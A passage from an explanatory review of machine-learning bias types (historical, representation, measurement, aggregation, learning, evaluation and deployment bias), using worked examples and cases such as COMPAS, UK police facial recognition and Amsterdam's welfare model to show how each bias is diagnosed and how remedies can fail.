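Here *n* is the number of examples from the group. The first term shrinks as *n* grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose the error for women is 20% with 1,000 examples and 15% with 4,000. If β is 0.5, then δ is 10%, and 16,000 examples should bring the error down to 12.5%. If the error for men also levels off at 10%, the gap comes from a shortage of women in the data. If it levels off at 4%, more data of the same kind will not close the gap. In practice δ is hard to estimate, because the first term dominates at the sample sizes most teams have.

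The curve is also calculated as if the labels were correct, so it cannot reveal measurement bias, which is easily confused with a shortage of data. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with a hypothetical example of two colleagues at a hospital. A researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, so she adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the results improve. A co-worker's model seldom rates women as suitable laboratory technicians. He also collects more records of women, but his results don't change, because his labels are human ratings of the candidates and the new ratings contain the same prejudice as the old ones.

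### Measurement bias

Developers can seldom train a model directly on what they want to predict, so they use a proxy, such as a credit score for creditworthiness, a diagnosis for illness or an arrest for crime. Measurement bias occurs when the proxy reflects the real thing poorly, or reflects it differently across groups. A college might measure student success by grade average alone and miss other kinds of success. If managers monitor one factory site more closely than others, they will record more mistakes there, and may then monitor it even more closely. Doctors may underdiagnose a condition in some groups, which makes a diagnosis a less reliable measure of illness in those groups.

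The standard example is the use of arrests as a proxy for crime. COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, has helped American judges and parole officers decide on release. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same amount of crime leads to more arrests there. Suppose 10% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence in a given year, and police catch 20% of offenders in one and 40% in the other. The arrest rates are then 2% and 4%. A model that predicts arrests accurately will rate people in the second neighbourhood twice as risky, although they offend no more often. Testing the model against later arrests would not reveal the problem, because the same policing produces the test data.

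COMPAS was significantly more likely to wrongly class Black defendants as high-risk than white defendants. Suresh and Guttag attribute this to measurement bias, but the difference does not establish the cause. Chen and colleagues note that a score that satisfies sufficiency, so that equal scores mean equal risk, cannot also equalise several kinds of error rate unless it is perfect or the outcome is equally common in all groups. False positive rates could therefore differ even if arrests measured crime without error.

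A team should suspect biased labels when a label records somebody's judgement or depends on how hard somebody looked. To confirm the suspicion, it needs a second measure that does not share the fault, such as a survey of offending, or new labels from people who do not know which group each case belongs to. *From Detection to Mitigation* compared how much eight radiologists disagreed across subgroups of 500 patients. Greater disagreement in one group suggests that its labels are less reliable. Equal disagreement is weaker evidence that the labels are equally reliable, because all eight may have learned to overlook the same thing.

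The arrest example also borders on historical bias, since arrest records accurately reflect unequal policing in the world. Which type of bias applies depends on how the records will be used. A police force can use them to estimate how many cells it will need, but a judge predicting who will commit another crime cannot treat arrests as an accurate measure of crime.

### Aggregation bias

Aggregation bias arises when a single model serves groups for which the same inputs mean different things. The developers have assumed that *P*(*Y* | *X*), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, is the same for every group.

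Suppose 80% of male borrowers with a career break repay their loans, and 95% of female ones, perhaps because the breaks have different causes. A model that does not distinguish by sex will predict the same repayment rate for both. With equal numbers of men and women in the data, it will predict 87.5%, which is 7.5 points too high for men and 7.5 points too low for women. With 900 men and 100 women, it will predict 81.5%, which is only 1.5 points too high for men but 13.5 points too low for women.

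This makes aggregation bias easy to mistake for representation bias. Having too few women in the data made the error worse, but equal numbers of women and men would not have removed it. A team can look for errors that lean in one direction among people with the same inputs. Suresh and Guttag add that suspecting a difference takes some knowledge of the field. They expect the problem to be common in medicine, where women and men with similar underlying conditions may have different symptoms. In their main example, researchers who studied the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago hired people from the community to interpret them. Emojis and hashtags had local meanings, and some phrases that would sound aggressive elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper. A general language tool would have misread the posts.

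To test for aggregation bias, the team can fit a second model that treats the groups separately and compare both models on new cases from each group. Chen and colleagues provide a way to interpret the result. They divide each group's error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

"Bias" here has its statistical sense of error that arises because the type of model is too rigid to fit the group. Variance is error that depends on which records happened to be in the training sample, and it is often larger for groups with few records. Noise is error that no model could avoid with the available inputs. It is hard to estimate, but it is the same for any two models that have the same information, so it doesn't affect the difference between their errors. If the separate model does clearly better for women, the shared model was probably too rigid. If it does no better, the team has learned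 less, because 100 women may be too few to train a model on, or the inputs may lack something that matters for women, such as the reason for a career break.

### Learning bias

The way a team trains its model can widen a gap that was small in the data. Suresh and Guttag call this learning bias and give two examples. Differential privacy, which limits how much a finished model can reveal about any one person in the data, also reduces the influence of rare records. Compressing a model has a similar effect, because a model with limited capacity retains information about the most frequent features and loses the rest.

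An average error rate can hide the harm that compressing a model does to a minority group. Suppose a full-size model makes errors on 8% of majority cases and 12% of minority cases, and its compressed version on 9% and 20%. If the minority makes up 5% of the cases, the overall error rises only from 8.2% to about 9.6%. The team may well accept that for a cheaper product, even though the gap between the groups has grown from 4 percentage points to 11.

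An experiment can confirm learning bias fairly directly. The team trains two versions on the same data, changing only the suspected choice, and compares the gaps. It should repeat both runs several times because training involves chance. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* reports a similar comparison between original image encodings and encodings with information erased, using three random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance element).

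Learning bias mostly harms groups that are already scarce in the data, so people easily mistake it for representation bias. Both are often present. If the gap between groups changes when a different training method is used on the same data, the training method accounts for at least part of the gap.

### Evaluation bias

Evaluation bias occurs when the benchmark, the dataset on which developers test and compare models, does not represent the people who will encounter the finished system. Its effects can spread beyond one project because many developers build models to do well on the same popular benchmarks.

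Commercial face analysis tools performed much worse on dark-skinned women than on other people, and common benchmarks did not reveal this. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in the Adience benchmark and 4.4% in IJB-A. Suppose a tool misidentifies the gender of 30% of these women and 1% of everyone else. Its overall error on IJB-A would be about 2.3%, so a customer would see an accuracy of almost 98%.

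The choice of metric can mislead people even when the test set is well balanced. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the British laboratory tested the software that police use to compare photographs of unknown suspects with custody images. It recruited 401 people, with similar numbers of women and men in its main ethnic groups, and searched for their faces among about 180,000 images. A false positive was a search for somebody who was not in the database that still returned a candidate above the match threshold. The results depended heavily on that threshold:

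| Threshold | False positives, everyone | Black women | White women | Correct matches found, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% | 99.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall false positive rate was 2.7%, but the rate for Black women was almost 100 times that for white women. Separate figures for women (3.8%) and for Black people (5.5%) would not have shown how high the rate was for Black women, or that it was only 0.4% for Black men. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software found the correct match for 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of Black people.

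A balanced test set does not represent actual use. Most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the photograph, and the police arrest far fewer Black women than white men. Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates when the test used a threshold of 0.7 and equal numbers of photographs from each group. Their share fell to 9% when the laboratory reweighted the photographs to match arrest figures. Evaluators therefore need enough people from each group to measure its error rate, and the real mix of cases to work out who is affected and how often.

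Representation bias can consist of a shortage of certain people in the training data, which makes the model worse. If the test data also has too few of them, that is evaluation bias, and it keeps the team from noticing the problem. To check for evaluation bias, the team can retest the unchanged model on enough cases from each group and see whether a gap appears that did not show in the original benchmark results.

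### Deployment bias

Deployment bias arises when people use a model for something other than the problem it was built to solve. Developers often test a model as if its output were the final decision, although in practice a person reads the output and decides. That person may trust the output too much, or notice it only when it confirms a first impression.

Suresh and Guttag again use risk assessment tools as their example. Developers built these tools to predict whether a person would commit another crime, but some courts have used them to help set the length of sentences. A prediction of future crime does not show how much punishment somebody deserves. Suresh and Guttag also cite a study of such tools in Kentucky, where testing the tool in isolation had created unrealistic expectations of its benefits.

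A team might notice that its test results look fair while the final decisions do not. It can then compare the model's recommendations with those decisions for each group, and ask staff what they use the model for. The comparison also distinguishes deployment bias from evaluation bias, the most similar type, since both appear only after a successful test. If the recommendations are worse for one group in daily use, the test was flawed, which is evaluation bias. If the recommendations are as good as the test promised but the decisions are not, the problem is how people use them, which is deployment bias.

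The British police software is a less clear case of deployment bias. It does not quite fit the definition, because the police were using the software for its intended purpose. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned of the disparities in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced them. The share of searches that produced a possible match also fell, from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. The reversal shows that the people who operate a system can restore a disparity by changing one setting.

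The current threshold was not public, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives a rate of correct matches above 99% at the police's setting, which corresponds to a threshold of roughly 0.8 or lower in the National Physical Laboratory's table. The Home Office points out that a trained user and an investigating officer examine every possible match. The laboratory did not test this human review, so its figures don't show whether reviewers reject false matches equally well for every group. The police could find out by mixing known false matches into the reviewers' work and counting how many they accept for each group.

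### Why one problem can have two names

Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that their seven types of bias can overlap. For example, they use criminal risk assessment to illustrate both measurement and deployment bias. They still separate the types because distinct categories are less confusing and easier to tackle.

Some projects have several faults, and a reviewer should record each one separately. A benchmark may lack dark-skinned women and also contain stereotypes, such as the one Guilbeault and colleagues found in Adience, where women appeared younger than men. In other projects a single fault, such as unequal policing, fits two definitions, and its classification depends on the intended use, as with Danks and London's self-driving car. An audit office that counts biases by type should expect to count some problems more than once.

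### Separating three biases in one system

Since several types can be present together, one positive finding should not end the search. The following order works roughly backwards through the life cycle, and puts checks that others depend on first:

1. **Compare recommendations with final decisions.** If a gap appears only in the decisions, suspect deployment bias.
2. **Repeat the evaluation by group on cases that resemble actual use.** If the first test missed a gap, there is evaluation bias, and the team still has to find out what caused the gap.
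3. **Have independent people relabel a sample without knowing the groups.** Systematic differences from the old labels point to measurement bias. Learning curves and model comparisons are unreliable until this is done, because they treat the labels as correct.
4. **Compare the sample with the population, then draw learning curves.** A shortage together with a falling curve points to representation bias.
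5. **Compare a shared model with one that treats the groups separately.** A clear improvement points to aggregation bias.
6. **Retrain on the same data with a different method.** If the gap changes, learning bias contributes to it.
7. **Compare the data with an outside count.** If sample and labels are sound and an unjust pattern remains, it is historical.

Amsterdam's Smart Check shows why the order matters. The city built this model to select welfare applications for investigation. The evidence comes from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis of the city's code and results by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Its findings fit Suresh and Guttag's categories of evaluation, measurement and representation bias, though it does not use their terms.

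The City of Amsterdam explained in the Dutch government's register of algorithms that an employee checked the applications the model flagged. The flags already differed between groups, so deployment bias cannot fully explain the differences.

The second check reveals an evaluation problem. When the city tested its first model on applications from 2021 and 2022, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens. After the city reweighted the training data, applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities had almost equal shares of false positives. In a live pilot in 2023, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men, which the earlier test had not predicted.

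The model learned from past cases that staff had labelled as worth investigating or not, and the city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The error rates that Lighthouse Reports gives for the original model can be used to estimate how often staff judged each group worth investigating. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants labelled not worth investigating. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that staff judged about 40% of non-Dutch applicants not worth investigating, and therefore about 60% worth investigating. The same calculation shows that they judged 47% of Dutch applicants worth investigating. The two groups may really have differed, or staff may have judged them differently. Only independent relabelling could tell, so measurement bias is strongly suspected but not established.

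The evidence for representation bias is stronger. Because the training data came from past investigations, more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the old process had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. Among the Dutch applicants whom the original model flagged, 39.6% were false positives. If the model's error rates stayed the same but only 7% of applicants merited investigation, it would correctly flag about 31 of every 1,000 applicants and wrongly flag about 240, so almost nine in ten flags would be wrong. Lighthouse Reports likewise concludes that the pilot's threshold was probably too low for the real population.

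A higher threshold would have reduced false flags, but it would not explain why the bias changed direction. Investigators may have judged cases differently in the pilot, when their findings affected applicants, than in the earlier test, when they did not. Blind relabelling of cases from both periods could test this. The city could not compare the pilot with its old process because the model had completely replaced it. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

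## Matching the remedy to the type of bias

In Suresh and Guttag's example, adding more records of women improved a heart-attack model but not a model of job candidates, because the second model's labels were prejudiced ratings. Suresh and Guttag explain the difference by describing a machine learning project as a chain of functions, where a remedy that changes one function can leave an error in another.

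### The pipeline as a chain of functions

The chain begins with what the team would really like to know. At a bank, *X* could stand for the applicants' actual finances and *Y* for whether they are creditworthy. The bank works with proxies for both: measured inputs *X*′, such as declared income, and a recorded label *Y*′, such as whether a past borrower missed a payment. Six functions connect these quantities:

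- ***s*** draws the development sample from the target population.
- ***r*** turns the real circumstances *X* into the measured inputs *X*′.
- ***t*** turns the real outcome *Y* into the label *Y*′.
- ***f*** is the learned function, which predicts *Y*′ from *X*′. The team would prefer one that predicts *Y* from *X*.
- ***k*** computes the evaluation results from the model's predictions on test data, which may have their own sampling and measurement.
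- ***h*** produces the final decision, *d* = *h*(*f*(*x*), *z*). Here *x* is a new applicant's data and *z* is anything else that affects the decision, such as a loan officer's impression.

Each of the seven types of bias arises at a particular point in the chain. The table below follows Suresh and Guttag, except for the last column's entries on learning, evaluation and deployment bias, which apply their reasoning to cases they do not discuss.

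| Type | Where the fault is | Changes that can reach it | A change that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | *X* and *Y* across the whole population | Deliberate over- or undersampling | More data of the same kind |
| Representation | The choice of population, or *s* | A better-chosen population or sample | New labels or a new training objective |
| Measurement | *r* and *t* | Better proxies, more careful labelling | More data measured in the same way |
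| Aggregation | The form of *f* | A model that can treat groups differently, or transformed inputs | Predictions that ignore group membership |
| Learning | How the team optimises *f* | A different objective or training method, sometimes a more balanced sample | A better test set alone |
| Evaluation | *k*, or the test data | Results by subgroup, a more representative benchmark | Any new model that the team judges on the old benchmark |
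| Deployment | *h* | Interfaces that show uncertainty, models that people can interpret | Higher accuracy alone |

Correcting aggregation bias can require giving a model information about group membership, even though a common instinct is to withhold it to make the model fair. The 2019 version of the framework gives the example of HbA1c, a blood test that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. HbA1c levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between women and men, and a model without information about ethnicity and gender cannot allow for those differences. In hiring, however, Suresh and Guttag note that the law may forbid an employer to consider gender or ethnicity at all.

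Suresh and Guttag hardly changed their definition of historical bias between the two versions, but they moved it within their framework, which gave teams another remedy to consider. The 2019 version put it in *r* and *t*, together with measurement bias, and concluded that changes to sampling would probably not help. The 2021 version puts it in the population itself. Collecting more of the same data still fails, but a team may be able to counter the bias with a sample that deliberately departs from reality.

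Developers who deliberately make a system's output differ from reality need a goal, and the pipeline does not provide one. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should show the same share. They would leave the answer to the people involved, including those the results might harm. When they wrote, Google had recently changed its results to show more women.

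### Unequal diagnosis: an invented example

A hypothetical hospital has records of 1,000 women and 1,000 men. In each group, 100 people have a disease. Doctors have diagnosed 60 of the ill women, 90 of the ill men and nobody who is healthy.

The hospital trains a model on the diagnoses, and the model reproduces them perfectly. Compared with the records, it has a false negative rate of 0 in both groups. Compared with the patients' actual health, its rates are:

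- women: 40 missed out of 100 = 40%
- men: 10 missed out of 100 = 10%

The fault is in *t*, the step from illness to diagnosis. If the hospital doubles its data on women, the same doctors will have made the new diagnoses, so the data will include 200 ill women, 120 of them diagnosed. The model will miss the other 80, which is still 40%.

Re-examining a random sample exposes the error. Of the 940 women without a diagnosis, 40 are ill, compared with 10 of the 910 men. If the hospital re-examines half of each group, it should find about 20 missed cases among the women and 5 among the men. A sample of 50 women and 50 men would be too small, because it would probably include about two ill women and at most one ill man. The sample also has to be random, because if the doctors re-examine only the patients flagged by the model, all of them will turn out to be ill and the model will look perfect.

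Now imagine that the diagnoses are all correct, but the training data include very few women. This model also misses 40% of ill women and 10% of ill men. Patients suffer the same harm in both cases, but the evidence and the effect of the remedies differ:

| | Women underdiagnosed | Few women in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rates in the records (women, men) | 0%, 0% | 40%, 10% |
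| True false negative rates (women, men) | 40%, 10% | 40%, 10% |
| Effect of more records of women | None | The women's rate should fall |
| Re-examination of undiagnosed patients | Finds missed cases, mostly women | Confirms the records |

The hospital with faulty diagnoses has the harder problem, since its ordinary tests don't reveal it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows the same effect in simulations. As the error in one group's labels grew, the model's predictions stayed calibrated to the recorded labels, so about 30% of people with a predicted risk of 30% had the recorded outcome. But the predictions matched the true outcomes less and less.

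An audit that looks for disagreements between a model and its labels has a similar weakness. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested such an audit on models that outline objects in images and found that it underestimated severe bias when the models had learned the annotators' errors. The paper's remedy depends on a reference group with sound annotations, and may reproduce the bias if every group's annotations are faulty. The paper therefore recommends using expert assessment or a verified subset of the data to choose the reference group.

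### Taxonomies that come with remedies

Some taxonomies go further than Suresh and Guttag's by listing specific methods for each type of bias. *Managing Bias in Machine Learning Projects* (Fahse, Huber and van Giffen, 2021) reviews 55 articles and matches eight types of bias with 25 methods. It arranges both by the six phases of CRISP-DM, a widely used process model for data projects that runs from understanding the business to deployment. Measurement, representation, evaluation and deployment bias have the same names as in Suresh and Guttag's taxonomy, and "social bias" is close to what Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. The other three types are label, algorithmic and feedback bias.

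The arrangement by phase is useful because the time to act on a bias is often before it appears. Deployment bias arises when people use the system, but Fahse and colleagues want the team to discuss likely uses, and any it should rule out, while defining the problem. To prevent representation bias, they suggest plotting the data to find one-off events. After a natural disaster, for example, many people in one area may default on their debts, and a model could then treat everyone from that area as a bad risk. Testing a quick prototype in the field can reveal groups that the team overlooked.

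A framework like this is only as reliable as the team's diagnosis. The hospital might call its problem social bias, reasoning that society takes women's symptoms less seriously. Fahse and colleagues list data massaging as one method for addressing social bias. It ranks people by their predicted chance of the favourable label, then changes the labels of those nearest the dividing line. Some members of the disadvantaged group gain the favourable label and an equal number from the other group lose it, so the total number of favourable labels stays the same.

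At the hospital, a diagnosis counts as favourable because it leads to treatment. Massaging would raise the number of diagnosed women from 60 to 75 and lower the number of diagnosed men from 90 to 75, although the 15 men who would lose their diagnosis are all ill. If the 15 women it picked all happened to be ill, the model's false negative rate, measured against actual illness, would fall from 40% to 25% for women and rise from 10% to 25% for men. The rates would then be equal, but the total number of missed patients would still be 50.

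Reweighing, another method on the list, leaves the labels alone and changes how much each record counts in training. The usual weight for a group *a* and label *y* is:

*w*(*a*, *y*) = *P*(*a*) *P*(*y*) / *P*(*a*, *y*)

Each diagnosed woman would count as 1.25 people and each diagnosed man as about 0.83. The 40 women the doctors missed would still be recorded as healthy. If the hospital instead classifies the problem as measurement bias, the same framework recommends consulting domain experts and estimating how well the proxy matches the real quantity. Those steps would bring the hospital much closer to re-examining its patients.

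*Assessing and Enforcing Fairness in the AI Lifecycle* (Calegari, Castañé and colleagues, 2023) classifies bias mitigation methods by the phase in which a team applies them and the kind of fairness they aim for, such as independence or separation. For example, a team can look up pre-training methods for equalising approval rates. But it has to choose a fairness criterion first, and the survey does not sort methods by the cause of the problem, even though it acknowledges that many of them work only for specific types of bias.

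The survey by Calegari and colleagues is more helpful on the remedies' drawbacks. Relabelling people may not be legitimate, and it sometimes makes the classifier worse. Reweighting can make a model less stable and harder to explain. Adjusting the scores after training may require knowing each person's group when the decision is made, which the law may not permit. Omitting sensitive attributes tends to reduce accuracy without reducing discrimination, since other variables can stand in for them.

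Matching a remedy to a bias is difficult partly because research on finding biases is often separate from research on removing them. Hashky and Ragan (2026), in *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches*, classified the remedies in 100 conference papers published from 2018 to 2024. They excluded papers that only detected bias or audited a system, which was reasonable for a review of remedies. But they observed that the exact origin of a bias can be hard to identify, so a practitioner would need both kinds of paper.

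A team can follow a checklist of general precautions, such as writing rules for annotators or diagramming how the inputs depend on one another, without identifying the type of bias. These precautions are sensible at the start of most projects, but they are much less help to a hospital that already has ten years of faulty diagnoses and has to decide what to do with them.

### When the data fit more than one type

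A team can match remedies to types of bias only if it can tell the types apart, and sometimes the data do not allow this. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses a simulation model by Baumann and colleagues in which historical and measurement bias in the label are mathematically equivalent. The two have separate parameters only to record their different origins, past injustice and poor labelling. No analysis of the simulated data could distinguish them, although a real team might respond to historical bias by changing its goals and to measurement bias by relabelling. To choose, the team would have to find out how people created the records.

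A fault in the inputs can also look like a fault in the labels. One way to test a model that scores applicants is to change the signs of gender in an application, keep everything else the same and see whether the score moves. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows that it can move even if the labels are completely fair. For a linear model, the average change in the score is:

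change = Δ · α

Δ is the average shift in the inputs when the gender changes, and α contains the model's weights for those inputs. Suppose that public service predicts success and is more common among women, but the inputs do not record it. The model then gives some weight to other inputs that vary with gender, as substitutes. If changing the gender raises one of these by 0.5 and its weight is 0.2, the score rises by 0.1. To remove this effect, the team would have to add the missing information about public service. New labels would not remove it, because the fault is in *r* and not in *t*.

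A team can sometimes rule out an explanation by working through its consequences. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) imagine a fair world whose data pass through a biased process before anyone sees them. A good remedy recovers an accurate model of the fair world from the biased data. They study label bias, which changes people's labels, and selection bias, which removes people from the data.

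An American healthcare algorithm had label bias because it used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need, although hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. The Dutch tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud after it used a model to select people for audits. The model's training data relied heavily on tips from the public, who may have been more likely to report foreigners. If so, the data had selection bias, because too many of the fraud cases involved foreigners.

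The analysis also requires an assumption about what the fair world looks like. Under statistical parity, women and men succeed equally often overall. Under the assumption that Favier and colleagues call "We're All Equal", women and men with the same qualifications succeed equally often, but their qualifications may differ. One of their toy datasets shows how much depends on this choice. It records how many candidates of each sex and degree got a favourable label:

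| Degree | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| Total | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

Favier and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's sex and true outcome. In the data, every man with a doctorate has a favourable label and no man with a bachelor's degree does, so none of the men's labels can be wrong. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have a favourable label, so at least two thirds of the women who deserved one must have received it. Since 27% of all the women have a favourable label, at most 27% ÷ ⅔, or about 41%, can have deserved one, compared with 71% of the men. Under this assumption, label bias cannot have produced these data from a world with statistical parity.

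"We're All Equal" fits the data very well. At every level of education, the women's rate is exactly two thirds of the men's (for bachelor's degrees both are zero). This pattern would result if a third of deserving women had lost their favourable label. In that case, the team could correct the model by using a lower threshold for women.

Favier and colleagues caution that such a test requires exact knowledge of the probabilities, which no small dataset can supply, and that several patterns of bias may fit the same data, each with its own threshold. Their assumption about wrong labels may also be false, as it is at the invented hospital. The model there could reproduce the diagnoses perfectly only because the missed women differed in their recorded data from the women with a diagnosis, so a lower threshold for women would not necessarily find the missed women.

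### Remedies that fail or shift the harm

If the bias came from selection, forcing equal outcomes can overshoot the fair model. Suppose a bank's female and male applicants are equally good risks. Half of each group have savings, and 80% of them repay, compared with 20% of those without savings, so 50% of each group repay overall. The bank has records for all 1,000 men but has lost the records of three quarters of the 500 women who repaid.

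The remaining 625 women include 200 with savings and 425 without. Only 20% of these women repaid, so a model that copies the records will show a gap of 30 percentage points between men and women. But a fair model, which gives everyone with savings an 80% chance of repaying and everyone else 20%, will also show a gap. Its average prediction will be 50% for the men and 39% for the women in the records, because women with savings are now scarce in the data. A team that reduces the gap will do some good until the gap reaches 11 points, but reducing it to zero will move the predictions away from the correct ones.

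Favier and colleagues prove the general result behind this example. If selection bias harmed one group but not the other, the fair model's average predictions will differ between the groups in the biased data, unless the inputs carry no information about the outcome in the affected group. The fairness measure is therefore biased when computed on that data.

Equalising error rates has a similar problem when one group's labels are less reliable than the other's. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) simulated wrong labels for 40% of the majority and between 0 and 45% of the minority, then applied a remedy that requires equal error rates (separation). The more the groups' rates of wrong labels differed, the further the model's predictions for the minority were from those of the best possible classifier.

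For example, if half of each group is truly positive, and 40% of the majority's labels and 20% of the minority's are wrong, a model that classifies every case correctly will appear to have a false negative rate of 40% for the majority and 20% for the minority. The remedy will then alter a faultless model to correct an apparent unfairness to the majority.

In language models, a remedy for one kind of stereotype can make another worse. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four methods on ten open models with one to seven billion parameters. Two of the methods compare the model's internal activations for pairs such as "He is" and "She is" to find a "bias direction", then remove it from the activations. The third puts an instruction to avoid stereotypes before the text, and the fourth edits a small part of the model's weights. The researchers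 aimed each method at one dimension at a time (gender, race, religion or profession) and then measured bias in all four dimensions.

The StereoSet benchmark pairs a sentence with a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated continuation. The stereotype score is the percentage of items for which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical continuation than to the anti-stereotypical one, so the ideal is 50. A model that guesses at random would also score 50, so the benchmark separately measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to a meaningful continuation than to an unrelated one. The debiasing methods sometimes reduced the bias they targeted, but they frequently increased other biases or made the model less coherent.

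The results for religion rest on only 78 items, so a score near 50 has a standard error of almost 6 points, and small changes could be chance. Still, the exact figures don't affect the practical advice from Chand and colleagues, who recommend that after any remedy, teams test the dimensions they were not trying to change. They also cite earlier research on word embeddings, which found that removing a bias direction can leave biased concepts clustered together, even though a measurement along that direction would suggest that the bias had gone.

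*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that the definition of subgroups can "make or break" a remedy, and it warns against applying one to a group just because the model performs badly on it. For example, a chest X-ray model might fail on images from one type of machine, which a hospital uses mostly for women. Weighting women's records more heavily would also add weight to many images from machines that cause no problem. Grouping the records by machine would be closer to the cause.

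### The dispute over remedy tables

In the final version of their framework, Suresh and Guttag explicitly decline to give a table or checklist of remedies because they do not want to imply that "a comprehensive or generalizable set of solutions" exists. They instead offer a structure for thinking through problems and judging whether a given remedy is appropriate. They also want it to inform decisions about when not to deploy a system, an option that a list of technical methods can easily omit.

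The evidence on failed remedies supports their caution. A table that recommended equal error rates for "data bias" would be wrong for the simulated groups with unequal label noise, and one that recommended more data would be wrong for the hospital. Fahse and colleagues acknowledge that their own mapping has a related limit, because they did not investigate how biases affect one another, or whether a method for one bias makes another more or less likely or changes how well other methods work.

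However, people do not necessarily reason more carefully without a table. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* describes a class of 37 graduate students who had all taken at least one machine learning course. After a lecture of about 45 minutes on how choices at each stage can cause harm, they had 30 minutes to discuss an application in small teams and write down a harm, its likely sources and possible remedies.

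Many groups struggled both to identify the cause of a harm and to choose a remedy for that cause. A group that studied a child welfare tool suggested that recording race in only three categories was one reason the tool harmed Black families, but gave no plausible mechanism. The same group proposed choosing the training cases at random. A group working on online exams wanted to reduce errors by telling students what behaviour the software would flag as cheating. Several groups blamed "biased data" and recommended more comprehensive data, which is too vague to act on. The exercise shows that the groups needed help, but not that a table of remedies would have provided it, because no group had one.

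A legal case gives a more practical reason to want guidance. In 2020 the American lender Upstart, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed to investigate Upstart's lending model for racial discrimination. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in approval rates between Black and white applicants, so they looked for an alternative model that would discriminate less and perform about as well. They rejected the usual fairness methods, apparently because using race to adjust a model could itself break the law. Instead they built and tested models with many different combinations of inputs.

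They found a less discriminatory model that performed somewhat less well, but by the time they finished the search, Upstart had already updated its own model. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* argues that tools for locating the source of the disparity might have led to a better alternative sooner. Nobody has rerun the search with such tools, so this is a conjecture. But the case does show the drawbacks of searching at a single point in the pipeline without first looking for the cause.

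Much of the objection to tables concerns entries that give only a type of bias and a method. An entry can also state the method's assumptions and how to check them. Collecting more records of women assumes that the labels are as accurate for women as for men, which a team can check by re-examining a random sample. Using a separate threshold for each group assumes that the wrongly labelled people resemble the correctly labelled ones and that the law allows the team to use group membership. A hospital or bank that can't confirm a remedy's assumptions would then have a reason to reject it before paying for it.

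## How much of the known bias the taxonomies cover

A team looks for the biases it knows about, so it can easily overlook a type that its taxonomy leaves out. Suresh and Guttag name seven types of bias, other researchers name more than forty, and a study in medicine searched for 235. These totals count different things, so a higher total does not necessarily mean broader coverage. Some of the longer lists leave out problems that Suresh and Guttag include.

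### Three surveys of machine learning

In *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019), Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues describe 23 types of bias. They took the most important ones from two earlier works, one by Suresh and Guttag and one on social data, and added others from other papers, without trying to collect every known type. As a result, many of their types concern online platforms. One is temporal bias, which arises when populations or behaviour change over time. For example, people on Twitter may start a discussion under a hashtag and then continue it without the hashtag, so a researcher who collects posts by hashtag will miss the later part.

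*A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) covers more than forty sources of bias in six stages, from the literature review to publication. It builds on older work on errors in research, including a catalogue of 109 biases, and adapts the stages from that work to machine learning. The survey defines bias as systematic error, so it includes problems that have little to do with fairness. One is texture bias, the tendency of some image models to classify objects by surface rather than shape, which could lead a model to mistake a cat with an elephant's skin for an elephant.

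Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski's definition also excludes real, properly measured differences between populations, however unfair they are. By that definition, a lending model that correctly predicts more defaults in a long-underpaid group is unbiased, but Suresh and Guttag would call this historical bias.

Richardson and Gilbert used thematic analysis, which groups recurring ideas, to sort the biases they found in the fairness literature. Their taxonomy's main categories are Friedman and Nissenbaum's three: pre-existing, technical and emergent bias. Their text names 19 types under these, but five of them, such as "data collection bias", mainly group other types, so a reader could count either 14 or 19.

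The most detailed part of their tree covers how people use a system. It includes belief bias, when people are so sure of themselves that they ignore a model's results, and the curse of knowledge, when someone assumes that users have the background to use a model properly. Mehrabi and colleagues' survey lists 23 types of bias, but not these two or deployment bias, which Suresh and Guttag had already named.

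### One list in two versions

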